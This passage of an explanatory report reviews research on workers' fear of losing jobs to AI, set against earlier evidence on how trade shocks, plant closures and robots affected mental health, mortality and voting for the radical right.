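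Employees who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that people at work treated them with respect, were six to seven points less likely to fear for their jobs. This difference was concentrated among frequent AI users. The extra fear associated with frequent use was 6.8 points smaller among workers who felt most respected than among others, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt that their organisation cared about them. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, a working paper on the same question by Makridis (2026), estimates the reduction for workers who felt cared about at up to 9.0 points.

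Makridis concludes that good managers ease workers' fear of AI, but companies do not choose at random which employees to treat well. A firm that plans to replace its claims handlers may stop investing in them, and the handlers may notice. Their fear would then be justified, and a kinder manager would not change the firm's plans. Gallup also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells management advice to employers. A large employer could test the conclusion by training a randomly chosen half of its managers to discuss AI with their staff, then comparing fear among the staff of the two groups.

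### Studies that find little harm or a benefit

Gallup reports that 31% of American employees were engaged at work in both 2024 and the first half of 2026, down from 36% in 2020, so engagement was no lower in 2026 than in 2024 even though AI had spread. It also reports that access to AI by itself neither improves nor weakens employees' experience of work. These findings are compatible with Makridis's results. If fear of AI lowers engagement by 0.20 standard deviations in 19% of workers, it lowers the average by only about 0.04 standard deviations, and a small benefit to other workers would cancel that.

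*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, tested whether AI at work makes people feel threatened and whether that feeling lowers their wellbeing. Exposure to AI, including software that allocates tasks or tracks staff, was associated with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. But exposure explained almost none of the differences in how threatened people felt, and the links from exposure to wellbeing through threat disappeared once the analysis accounted for similarities between people in the same country. This suggests that feeling threatened is not the main way AI at work affects people, though being exposed to AI at work is different from expecting to lose a job to it.

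Giuntella, König and Stella (2025, *Scientific Reports*) also found no significant harm to mental health among German workers in occupations exposed to AI. Their data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, so they cover a period when few of these workers had reason to think AI could do their jobs.

Other studies link AI to better wellbeing at work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* used a Chinese survey from 2018 and found better mental health among workers whose workplaces used AI. The difference was larger for low-skilled workers and those born before 1980. Better working environments explained part of it, although AI was also associated with more overtime. The survey asked about AI only once, so healthier workers may simply have had jobs in more modern factories. Yamada and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond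 (2025) in which customer support staff became more productive with an AI assistant, their wellbeing improved and fewer of them left.

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. The Chinese and customer support studies measured the effects of working with AI, while the Japanese and Gallup studies measured the effects of fearing it. A claims handler can enjoy having software draft her letters and still lie awake worrying about what it will do to her job next year. The net effect on her depends on which is stronger, and a study that measures only one will be a misleading guide to the other.

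### A proposed diagnosis

In 2025 Stephanie McNamara and Joseph Thornton of the University of Florida proposed the term "AI replacement dysfunction" for the distress of people who face losing their work to AI. They describe symptoms including anxiety, insomnia, depression and a loss of professional identity. In their article in the medical journal *Cureus*, they argue that clinicians should look out for the condition. They do not report measurements from a group of patients, and the standard diagnostic manuals do not list the condition.

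In Psychiatric Times' *The Future of AI and Job Loss* (2026), Andrew Brown, the lead psychiatrist for the Boston Police Department, predicts "serial job loss and chronic uncertainty", leading to chronic anxiety. He bases this on what clinicians know about long unemployment and offers no new data.

Evidence from online discussion is weak too. *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026) analysed 1,454 comments from a Reddit thread and identified themes such as betrayal by employers and a lost sense of identity. The thread had asked for stories from people affected by automation, so it attracted people who had them. Two programs that classify the emotional tone of text also gave conflicting results, with one rating 52% of the sentiment positive and the other rating 51% negative.

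To justify a separate diagnosis, researchers would have to show that fear of AI produces a different pattern of symptoms from anxiety, depression or adjustment disorder (distress that follows an identifiable source of stress). They would also need to show that clinicians agree on who has it, and ideally that those patients need different treatment. The studies of German, French and Japanese workers do not provide this evidence because they used general measures of mental health. A new label might prompt doctors to ask patients about their work, though they can do that without one. The label could also lead doctors to treat what may be a reasonable response to a hiring freeze as a disorder.

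### Training, saving and choice of studies

Fear of replacement could make people more or less likely to train, depending on the training. Suppose a course at Irene's company would take £2,000 worth of her time and raise her pay there by £500 a year. If she has a 10% chance of leaving or losing the job each year, she can expect to collect the extra pay for ten years, or £5,000 in all. If she also sees a 20% yearly chance that AI will replace her, that falls to just over three years, or about £1,700, and the course is no longer worth taking. A course that other employers value would still be worth as much to her, and possibly more.

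Blasco and colleagues cite Innocenti and Golin (2022), who found that workers who feared losing their job to a machine or algorithm intended to do more training outside their workplace. The finding does not show how many of them enrolled. If these workers do train elsewhere, employers have less reason to pay for training, since workers take their skills with them when they leave.

The best evidence on saving is Hendren's finding that workers who expect to lose a job, for any reason, cut their spending beforehand. If workers who fear AI do the same and overestimate the danger, many will put off buying a house or having a child to prepare for a job loss that never happens. The savings would help those who do lose their jobs, particularly if finding another takes longer than it used to. Neither the Japanese study nor Gallup's study covers saving, so how much people save because of AI is unknown.

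Students' choices are harder to study than workers' fears. Irene's daughter chooses a degree once, so researchers can't compare her choice in a worried year with her choice in a calm one, and fashion, fees and graduate pay change at the same time as the news about AI. She also has to guess which occupations will be safe when she graduates and for decades afterwards. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking would have pointed her towards software development. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen applicants current estimates of AI exposure and checking a year later which courses they joined.

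## Illness and death where factories closed

Most workers who fear AI are still employed, and the fear is recent, so researchers can't yet count deaths from it, but they can count deaths in places that lost their factories. Some people there lost their jobs, others kept them and worried, and the whole area was growing poorer. Since job loss and poverty may also have contributed, the deaths give a rough upper limit on how many worry alone could have caused.

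### Measuring how hard a region was hit

The China shock began in the 1990s and grew much larger after 2000, when the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations. China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, describe the immense pressure this put on industries such as textiles and furniture. Economists measure each region's share of that pressure with a formula:

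exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs) × (rise in imports from China in that industry ÷ the industry's workers nationwide)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that yearly furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion and that 500,000 Americans make furniture. The rise is $20,000 per worker. Cement imports rise by $100 million and the industry has 100,000 workers, so the rise there is $1,000 per worker. Two towns have 10,000 workers each:

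| | Furniture jobs | Cement jobs | Exposure per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 2,000 (20%) | 100 (1%) | 0.20 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $4,010 |
| Town B | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) | 0.02 × $20,000 + 0.20 × $1,000 = $600 |

The towns have almost the same number of factory jobs, but Town A is nearly seven times as exposed. Researchers can therefore compare one factory town with another, rather than with a university town.

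Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture, which would be good for Town A. To exclude this, Autor, Dorn and Hanson used the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries to predict the growth in the United States in *The China Syndrome* (2012). They estimated that the shock explains about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The shock levelled off in 2010, but their later paper, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), found that the more exposed regions still had lower employment and incomes in 2019.

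### Deaths after the tariff threat ended and car plants closed

Pierce and Schott (2018), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, measured exposure by tariffs instead of imports. Before 2000, American tariffs on Chinese goods were low but would have jumped to rates set in 1930 if the president and Congress had not renewed the low rates each year. This risk discouraged American firms from buying in China, and Congress removed it in October 2000. The change mattered most in industries with a large gap between the two rates. A county's exposure is the average gap across its industries, weighted by their shares of its jobs in 1990, with services counted as zero. Since the high rates date from 1930, they cannot reflect how an industry was doing in the 1990s.

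Pierce and Schott followed 3,122 counties from 1990 to 2013. Until 2000, drug overdose deaths followed similar trends in more and less exposed counties. After that, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people than one at the 25th percentile. The average rate in 2000 was 5 per 100,000. The increase appeared only among white people, mostly between the ages of 20 and 54. Unemployment also rose in the more exposed counties, and more people left the labour force.

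Pierce and Schott found no clear effect on suicide or alcohol-related liver disease. The 2016 version of their paper had reported more suicides, so the result for overdoses is more reliable.

*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared 29 manufacturing counties near a car assembly plant that closed with 83 near plants that stayed open. Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 working-age adults than expected from the trend in the other counties (confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6), an increase of 85%. Among white men aged 18 to 34, the increase was 20.1 per 100,000.

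Opioid deaths in these counties had not begun to diverge before the closures. Companies often gave little warning, but they typically took a year or two to close a plant after announcing it, so many workers had time to worry. If worry had killed people quickly, deaths should have started to rise during that time. But a drug habit can take years to kill, so some people who died later may have started using drugs when the closure was announced. The closures also took place in only ten local labour markets, too few to reveal a small early rise.

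Both studies had only death rates for whole counties, so neither could identify who had worked in the factories. Studies that follow individual workers also find more deaths. *Health and mass unemployment events* (Davies, Homolova and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on people who lost jobs in mass closures. In one study, the death rate of workers who lost their jobs was 1.79 times that of comparison workers after one year, 1.35 times after four years and 1.11 times after twenty. Most of the studies in the review did not adjust for earlier health, so the figures may be too high.

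Deaths also rose among people who had not lost jobs. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, studied the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which exposed some American regions to competition from Mexico from 1994. Over the next 15 years, yearly mortality in a region with average exposure was 0.68% higher than it would otherwise have been. Men aged 25 to 44 at the start had the largest percentage increase, but people over 65 accounted for about half of the extra deaths because they die at much higher rates. Most of these older people were women, and many were widows. Few of them can have lost a factory job, but Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that some had relied on money from children or grandchildren who did.

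### Whether drugs explain the deaths

Opioids were another obvious cause of the rise in American overdose deaths. The painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996, doctors prescribed opioids freely, and states regulated them differently. Pierce and Schott cite the economist Christopher Ruhm, who argues that drug availability explains differences in overdose deaths better than economic conditions do. If opioids happened to reach factory counties at about the same time as imports, comparing counties would wrongly attribute deaths from opioids to the imports.

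Pierce and Schott tested this by controlling for the number of opioid laws each state passed, and the estimate barely changed. When they compared only counties within the same state and year, the increase was still visible but estimated much less precisely, partly because this comparison also removes real differences between states in their exposure to trade. Opioid laws are an imperfect measure of how many pills reached a particular town.

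NAFTA provides better evidence that opioids cannot explain all of the increase in deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues found that its effect on deaths held up when they allowed for the opioid epidemic, and that deaths rose from almost every major cause. Pierce and Schott, however, found no increase in deaths from internal causes such as cancer, so the two studies disagree about which causes of death increased.

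The two explanations can both be right. Where jobs disappeared, more people claimed disability benefits, and Pierce and Schott suggest that some of them first received opioids while making a claim. If so, losing a job may have been much more dangerous in Ohio, where opioid pills were plentiful, than in a country with few of them. Closures don't explain most of the epidemic. The 112 counties in the car plant study, including those whose plants stayed open, had only 3.4% of the country's opioid deaths among working-age adults.

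### Workers who kept their jobs

British data show more directly what happened to people who stayed in work. *Globalization and Mental Distress* (Colantone, Crinò and Ogliari, 2016) followed 10,121 people in the British Household Panel Survey from 2001 to 2007. The researchers matched each person with the five-year change in import competition in the industry where that person had worked the year before. Each year the survey asked twelve questions about problems such as lost sleep and unhappiness, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 (least distressed) to 100. They compared each person's answers over time, as Mikucka and colleagues did in Germany.

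Distress was 0.8 points higher, or about 6% of a standard deviation, in industries where import competition had risen by one standard deviation more. This is similar to the effect of doubling the number of robots per worker in German factories. In the version published in 2019, Colantone and colleagues estimated that a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of import competition would need £270 a year more in compensation for this distress than one at the 25th.

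Job loss explains very little of the extra distress. Import competition made people only slightly more likely to leave employment, so most of the increase must have been among people who still had jobs. The table's estimates come from multiplying the change in each possible cause by the distress associated with it, as in the German robot study.

| Possible cause | Change in share of workers (percentage points) | Difference in distress (points) | Contribution (points) |
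|---|---|---|---|
| Left employment | +0.1 | +2.30 | 0.002 |
| Completely satisfied with job security | −0.8 | −3.66 | 0.029 |
| Completely satisfied with workload | −0.7 | −4.53 | 0.032 |
| Expects promotion within a year | −0.3 | −0.80 | 0.002 |
| Expects to be better off next year | −0.4 | −0.27 | 0.001 |

Less secure jobs and heavier workloads mattered about equally, and far more than gloomier expectations about promotion or money. These contributions overlap and come from rounded figures, so they indicate only the ranking. Estimated together, all the channels, including pay, explained 25% of the total effect. The other 75% could be fear that the survey did not measure, since it asked about prospects over the next year and a worker in a shrinking industry may be more worried about the next ten. The unexplained part could equally come from a tense workplace or a declining town.

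Distress did not rise before imports did. Between 1994 and 2001, workers whose industries were about to face a larger rise in competition were, if anything, less distressed than others. Colantone and colleagues checked this to rule out a trend that was already under way, but the result also suggests that few workers saw the competition coming, or that expecting it did them little harm. Once competition increased, workers saved more and bought fewer durable goods such as washing machines, which fits Hendren's finding that workers cut their spending before a job loss.

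Colantone and colleagues also found that women became more distressed when their partners' industries faced more import competition, and that children whose fathers worked in such industries had lower self-esteem and life satisfaction. Miele found no such harm to partners of workers awaiting redundancy. This may be because Miele's study covers a few months of waiting, while Colantone's British study covers years of import competition.

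Evidence on people who keep their jobs when their workplace makes cuts is thinner, and the Finnish study of deaths after major cuts could not separate the effects of fear from those of heavier workloads. Anaf, Baum and colleagues (2013), in *The interplay between structure and agency in shaping the mental health consequences*, interviewed 33 people who lost their jobs when Mitsubishi cut back car production in South Australia. One, whom they call Tracy, started eight years before the plant shut and said, "From the day I started people were telling me it was finishing up." Two of the 33 said that losing the job had at least ended the stress of not knowing. But all of them were looking back after the loss, and they may have remembered the years before it as worse than they were.

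### What carries over to AI

The British results probably apply best to AI. Employees can become more distressed when their industry comes under pressure, even if few of them lose their jobs. If Irene's company responds to cheaper competitors by giving each claims handler more cases, she may suffer much as the British workers did, whether or not software replaces her.

The results on deaths are harder to apply to AI, because factory losses were concentrated in particular places. When a plant that employs a fifth of a town closes, shops lose customers and houses lose value, so former workers cannot easily sell their homes and move. Jobs that AI can do, such as customer service, programming and office administration, exist in almost every city. A town that depends on one call centre could still suffer as factory towns did. Pierce and Schott suggest that their results apply to AI if it causes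 similarly sudden and geographically concentrated losses.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2012), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, found that regions exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs between 1990 and 2007, while regions with many routine jobs that computers could do had no overall fall in employment.

The kind of job may matter as much as the place. Finkelstein and colleagues compared downturns by the share of the population in work. When trade with China lowered that share by one percentage point, mortality rose by 1.54%, although the margin of error runs from almost zero to about 3%. When the recession of 2007 to 2009 lowered it by one point, mortality fell by 0.75%. More than 90% of the employment lost to Chinese trade was in manufacturing, compared with 15% in the recession. Using differences between regions in the recession, they estimated that a one-point fall in manufacturing employment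 raises mortality by 1.4%, and that a one-point fall in other employment lowers it by 1.1%. The two figures roughly reproduce the recession's overall effect:

0.15 × 1.4 − 0.85 × 1.1 = −0.7%

By the same arithmetic, a downturn would raise mortality only if more than about 44% of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. The share among jobs lost to AI would probably be well below that, so a mechanical forecast is that those losses would lower mortality.

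That forecast is hard to trust. Most of the people who lived longer because of recessions were elderly and had not lost a job, and recessions end, whereas an occupation that AI takes over may not recover. Finkelstein and colleagues do not know why job losses from recessions and from factory closures have opposite effects. This may be because factory jobs were often better paid and more secure than any other work the employees could find. The same may be true for claims handlers with eleven years at one company, in which case the effects of losing their jobs could be more like those of a factory closure than a recession.

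So far AI also seems to be hurting different people than Chinese imports did. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that regions hit by those imports began to regain jobs after 2010, but that almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there. The existing workers never fully recovered their lost earnings. In the AI-exposed occupations of 2026, existing workers have mostly kept their jobs, while employers have hired fewer young people. Irene's daughter would have been more likely than most to benefit from a furniture town's recovery, but she is now in the group with the weakest prospects.

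The additional deaths in factory regions followed real job losses, but they include any that fear caused there. Unless the closures also saved some lives, fear cannot have caused more deaths than this total. That limit applies only to fear that differed between regions, because the studies compare more exposed counties with less exposed ones and cannot detect anything that affected both equally. If a forecast of mass unemployment frightened people in every county and raised mortality everywhere by 0.5%, these comparisons would show no effect. Much of the fear of AI comes from national news and is likely to affect all counties about equally.

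## How job threat changed votes, from factory decline to robots

People in places that lost their factories also began to vote differently. Studies that follow individual workers suggest that those who still hold a threatened job are especially likely to move to the radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites. The studies also suggest that workers who lose their jobs and become unemployed tend to stop voting, whereas a common explanation is that they turned against the parties they blamed.

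Most studies can't separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of fearing its loss, because they don't measure voters' fears. Researchers usually measure how many imports or robots a region's industries faced, or how easily machines could do an occupation's tasks, and then compare votes. A voter in an exposed town may be unemployed, afraid of becoming unemployed, or a retired teacher who has seen local shops close.

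### Chinese imports and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied American elections from 2000 to 2016, using the same kind of exposure measure as the studies of deaths in factory regions. State politicians often draw congressional districts in odd shapes that cut across local labour markets, so the researchers divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of a county and a district. They gave each piece the import exposure of its local labour market, then compared districts at the 75th percentile of exposure with districts at the 25th.

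| Outcome | Period | Difference in the more exposed places (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 |
| Republican share of the vote for Congress | 2002–2010 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Chance that a Republican won the seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican won the seat | 2002–2016 | +13.2 (borderline) |
| Republican share of the vote for president, by county | 2000–2016 | +1.0 (borderline) |

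Republicans won more seats without winning more votes, probably because they gained ground in closely fought districts and lost it in districts that one party already held safely. If the Republican share falls from 70% to 64% in one district and rises from 48% to 51% in another, the average falls by 1.5 points, but the party gains a seat. This explanation is not certain because the separate estimates for safe and competitive districts are imprecise.

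The effect on seats first appeared in the 2010 election, after imports from China had been growing quickly for a decade. Many candidates from the Tea Party, a movement on the right of the Republican Party, were elected to Congress that year. This delay suggests that economic damage changes who wins only when some candidate offers voters a way to act on it.

The political effect of import exposure also depended on a county's ethnic makeup. In counties where most people were non-Hispanic white, it helped conservative Republicans. In counties where they were a minority, it made a liberal Democrat 21.5 points more likely to win. Moderate Democrats lost out in both. Autor and colleagues suggest that economic blows strengthen people's attachment to their own ethnic or social group, and that some politicians exploit this. They also suggest that voters may be competing for shrinking public funds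 and backing whichever candidates seem to favour their group. They cannot separate the two explanations with their data, and they call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive".

Not every study finds that imports helped Republicans. A 2016 study by Che and colleagues found that Democrats gained votes for Congress in counties more exposed to Chinese competition, which is consistent with the small fall in the table. Exposure also seemed to hurt Republican candidates for president. The study covered elections from 1992 to 2008, including those in which a sitting president was running again, whereas Autor and colleagues compared only elections in which a president was stepping down.

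The one-point shift in the presidential vote is small, but in 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each. In a separate note, Autor and colleagues calculated that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency. The calculation assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed.

These figures do not show whether the people who changed their vote had lost a job. The rise in turnout may mean that many had not, since unemployed people usually vote less.

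### Brexit and western Europe

European evidence on this point is more direct. *Global Competition and Brexit*, a 2018 study by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, compared British regions by the growth of Chinese imports in their industries up to 2007, using Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for that growth. Regions where import growth was one standard deviation higher had a Leave share about two percentage points higher in the June 2016 referendum on European Union membership. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%.

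Their other study, *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, covered elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. In districts that faced a larger import shock, nationalist and radical-right parties won more votes and the electorate as a whole moved to the right. A shock one standard deviation larger added one to two percentage points to the radical right's vote share, a substantial gain when these parties averaged around 5%.

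Colantone and Stanig also found, in surveys of individual voters, that service workers, public employees and people outside the labour force responded in a similar way to factory workers in the same regions. Political scientists call such voting sociotropic, meaning that people respond to how their region or country is doing rather than to their own finances. A retired teacher cannot lose a factory job, so neither displacement nor personal job insecurity explains her vote, but she could still fear for her children or resent what has happened to her town.

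Bekhtiar (2025) finds that far-right parties in Austria draw much stronger support from voters who depend more on manufacturing jobs. Unemployment rose steadily as these jobs disappeared, so election results alone can't show whether the far right gained because voters feared losing work or because they had lost it.

### Robots

In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated how many robots each American local labour market had acquired from its mix of industries, and compared this with the 2016 presidential vote. Trump did better in places more exposed to robots, even after they allowed for exposure to trade and other explanations. They calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if the number of robots had not grown in the years before the election.

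These three states would also have changed hands under a smaller China shock. Both calculations can be right, because any cause that moved one voter in a hundred was enough to decide a state won by less than a point. They are little help in judging whether robots or imports mattered more.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They predicted each country's use of robots from how fast other countries adopted them. People more exposed to robots supported nationalist and radical-right parties more and rated their own economic circumstances as worse.

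A person's current job can be a misleading measure of their exposure to robots. A man who drives a delivery van may be in no danger from factory robots today, but he may be driving it because robots took the factory job he would otherwise have had. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore ignored people's current jobs and estimated which jobs someone of that kind would probably have held before robots spread. They multiplied the chance of each job by how easily machines could do it, added up the results and multiplied the total by the pace of robot adoption.

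Suppose, using invented numbers, that a young man without a degree in one region would once have had a 40% chance of a factory job, which scores 0.9 for automation, and a 60% chance of other work, which scores 0.5. His score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. In a region where his chance of a factory job would have been 10%, his score is 0.54. If the country's stock of robots grows by 10% that year, his exposure is 6.6 in the first region and 5.4 in the second, even if he works as a van driver in both.

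In 13 countries, people who were more exposed by this measure gave more support to the radical right. The result held when the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, a sense of threatened status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. The measure covers both people who lost a job to robots and people who never got one because of them, but it doesn't measure fear. A similar measure for AI would include Irene's daughter if she leaves university and finds that insurers have stopped hiring trainees.

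Carmakers use more than 70% of the robots in the international data that most studies of robots and votes rely on, according to Gallego and Kurer (2022) in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. Car plants are large, often unionised and clustered in particular towns, so these studies largely describe how car towns vote. The office work that AI can do is far less concentrated.

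### Workers who keep a threatened job and workers who lose it

Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) helps separate the effects of job threat from those of job loss. Kurer used surveys that followed the same people year after year in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. He focused on routine workers, such as machine operators and clerks, whose tasks follow fixed rules that computers can carry out. Some kept their jobs while their occupations shrank, and others moved to different work or became unemployed.

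According to Gallego and Kurer, routine workers who kept their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populist parties, while those who became unemployed tended to abstain. Kurer concluded that people's sense of losing social status, rather than poverty itself, wins these parties votes.

One likely reason for the abstention is that people without work lose the company and shared purpose that Jahoda described, which are much of what draws people into politics. Workers who fear losing their jobs still have colleagues to complain to and a job to defend.

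If other countries follow this pattern, regional figures can easily mislead. In a hypothetical town, 100 routine workers all vote, 20 of them for the radical right. A factory dismisses 10 of them, including two radical-right voters, and all 10 stop voting. Of the 90 who keep their jobs, 18 still vote for the radical right and another five join them out of fear of losing their jobs. The party's share among those who vote rises from 20% to nearly 26% (23 of 90). An analyst with only the town's results would see that a tenth of the workers had lost their jobs and that the radical right had gained almost six points. The analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the dismissed workers had switched to the radical right.

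The American rise in turnout is consistent with Kurer's finding, even though more people lost jobs in the exposed districts. Most registered voters there had not lost a job, and a modest rise in their turnout would outweigh abstention among the few who had. Turnout among registered voters also excludes people who never register, so it can miss some abstention.

Im, Mayer and colleagues compared workers across western Europe in 2019 and found a related pattern. Gallego and Kurer report that people in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for right-wing populists if they were "just about managing" on their income. Risk made no such difference among people who already found it difficult or very difficult to live on their income. Workers who are just coping still have something to lose, because losing their job would push them into hardship. But the researchers questioned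 each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's vote had changed as the risk grew.

A threat to a partner's job can also affect voters. In an article for Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, one researcher reports that the latent threat of unemployment matters for far-right support, but economic hardship does not. Having a partner at higher risk of unemployment makes people feel that their social status is under threat, even if their own job is fairly safe. This is consistent with the finding that 53% of Americans worry about AI taking a job in their household. If the partner effect also applies to AI, a poll that asks only about the respondent's own job will miss some of the voters whose votes AI could change.

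Mainstream parties, as well as right-wing populists, can gain votes when technology changes work. Gallego and Kurer cite Jane Gingrich (2019), who found that workers in routine occupations were more likely to vote for the populist right, and also more likely to vote for the mainstream left. They also cite their own work with Nikolas Schöll on British workers whose industries invested in computers. Many of these workers received modest, steady pay rises and became more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when the centre-right was in power. Workers who gain from a technology outnumber those who lose, so it can push some workers towards protest parties and still leave the government with more votes overall.

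Most experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI still have their jobs, like the routine workers who moved right in Kurer's study, but the young people whom employers aren't hiring have no job to protect. A German study by Frieder Mitsch (2020) found that people starting careers in occupations that technology could largely replace disproportionately supported the radical right. These young workers already had an occupation, though, and graduates who cannot find a first job might be more like the unemployed people in Kurer's study and not vote.

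### Status, hardship and the 2016 vote

In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz argued that economic hardship did little to explain Trump's victory. She used a panel of Americans who had answered questions before the 2012 and 2016 elections to compare changes in their circumstances with changes in their vote. According to *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, she found that people whose sense of status threat had changed were much more likely to have changed their support for the Republican candidate, while changes in personal economic hardship had no significant effect.

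The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data in the same year and argued that they were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status threat. Much of the dispute is over what the survey questions measure. Mutz treated attitudes to trade and to China as signs of status threat. People may dislike foreign competition because they want their country and their group to stay on top. But a machinist whose plant competes with Chinese imports may oppose trade to protect his wages. Both reasons lead to the same survey answer, and no statistical adjustment can separate them.

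A panel of this kind can show how people changed between two dates, but it is poor at showing the effect of anything that happened earlier. For example, a toolmaker who lost his job to imports in 2004 and has earned less ever since would have been equally badly off in 2012 and 2016, so in Mutz's comparison his hardship did not change and cannot explain his vote. The China shock had levelled off by 2010. Autor and colleagues estimated that it moved the presidential vote towards the Republicans by 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008, and by 1.0 between 2000 and 2016, so nearly all of the shift may have happened before Mutz's first interviews. Both figures are uncertain, but they show how imports could have moved votes even though Mutz found no effect of recent hardship.

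*Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* makes a similar point about the difference between short-term changes and long economic decline. It adds that Mutz studied one candidate in one election in one country, and that her measure of status threat depends on people's own perceptions. By contrast, the regional studies cover slow economic change over many years but have no data on what voters felt.

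Job threat doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument, because it can make people fear for both their pay and their standing. A clerk who keeps her job while the company halves her department may have both fears, even though a survey of her household finances would find no hardship. Kurer's results suggest that people like her are important, which supports both Mutz's finding that hardship was not the driver and Morgan's objection that economic causes remain.

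### Graduates who feel replaceable

Until recently, researchers looked for the political effects of automation among workers with less education, because graduates had mostly gained from computers. AI has made it doubtful that this pattern will hold. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses an OECD survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents rated how likely it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years. About a third of those with higher education thought it likely or very likely, a similar share to everyone else.

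Unlike most of the work on imports and robots, this survey recorded people's stated expectations. It also asked which party they would vote for. Knotz compared people in the same country with similar ages, incomes, industries and other characteristics. Among the 23,420 respondents who were working or otherwise economically active:

- Graduates who felt vulnerable were about three percentage points more likely than other graduates to support a right-wing populist party.
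- They were about two points less likely to support a left-wing party, but chance could explain this in the main analysis. It became statistically significant in simpler versions.
- Their support for green, conservative and liberal parties barely differed.
- Among people without higher education, feeling vulnerable made no significant difference to support for the populist right.

Feeling vulnerable also increased graduates' support for compensation such as unemployment benefits. People who want such benefits tend to prefer the left, which made the shift to the right slightly smaller than it would otherwise have been. Knotz suspects that most of the shift came from a stronger desire for order and conformity, which psychologists have linked to feeling threatened, but the survey did not measure that desire.

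The three points may not be an effect of fear. Knotz surveyed people only once, so some graduates may have supported the party before they became afraid. He could control for people's industry but not for their occupation in any detail. Distrust of institutions may also lead some graduates both to expect the worst from employers and to vote for populists.

Even if fear caused the whole difference, it would change few elections. If a third of graduates feel vulnerable and each is three points more likely to support the populist right, fear adds one point to its support among graduates. In Gallup's American polls, the share of graduates with a similar worry rose by 21 points between 2021 and 2026. At the same three-point difference, that rise would have added 21% × 3, or about 0.6 points. Among the closest American states of 2016, a shift of that size among graduates alone would have mattered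 only where the race was very tight. But the effect could have grown since 2022, because graduates who now use AI every day may fear losing work more strongly than those who ticked "likely" before ChatGPT existed.

The result for people without higher education is puzzling, since so many studies find that exposed routine workers move to the radical right. Part of the reason may be that Knotz combined early school-leavers with people who had vocational training. Among early school-leavers alone, those who felt vulnerable and had relatively high incomes were much more likely to support the populist right, at around 30%. That agrees with Im and colleagues' finding about workers who have something to lose. The workers exposed to automation may also be different people from those who say they fear it. A warehouse worker in an occupation with a high automation score may never think about robots,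 and vote for a populist because of the state of the town.

### Compensation and the vote against the government

If job threat loses governments votes, they have a reason to help the workers concerned. The best-known evidence that such help reduces the loss of votes comes from Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011). *Costly Jobs* studies Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offers training and income support to Americans who lose jobs because of foreign competition. Workers or their representatives petition for help, and officials decide whether to certify the group. Margalit used these petitions to count job losses from trade separately from other job losses in the same area.

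He found that the president's share of the vote fell more when local jobs were lost to foreign competition, especially through offshoring, than when they were lost for other reasons. The fall was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for assistance. This suggests that compensation softens the reaction, although certification was not random. For example, places with strong unions may be better at filing petitions for assistance, and union members may also vote differently after a closure.

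Gingrich, by contrast, compared countries and found that workers highly exposed to automation were no less likely to vote for populist parties where governments spent more on early retirement and public services, or where job protection was stricter. Gallego and Kurer, who report this finding, call it "concerning" because it suggests that compensation does not prevent workers from turning to protest parties.

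The studies measured different kinds of help and different votes. Margalit looked at votes against a sitting president and assistance for people who had already lost their jobs, while Gingrich looked at support for populists among workers who mostly still had theirs. If Kurer is right that the populist vote comes from people who are still employed, benefits that start after dismissal come too late to reach those voters. Knowing that such benefits exist might reassure a claims handler who still has her job, but a redundancy payment does not restore the status of a disappearing occupation.

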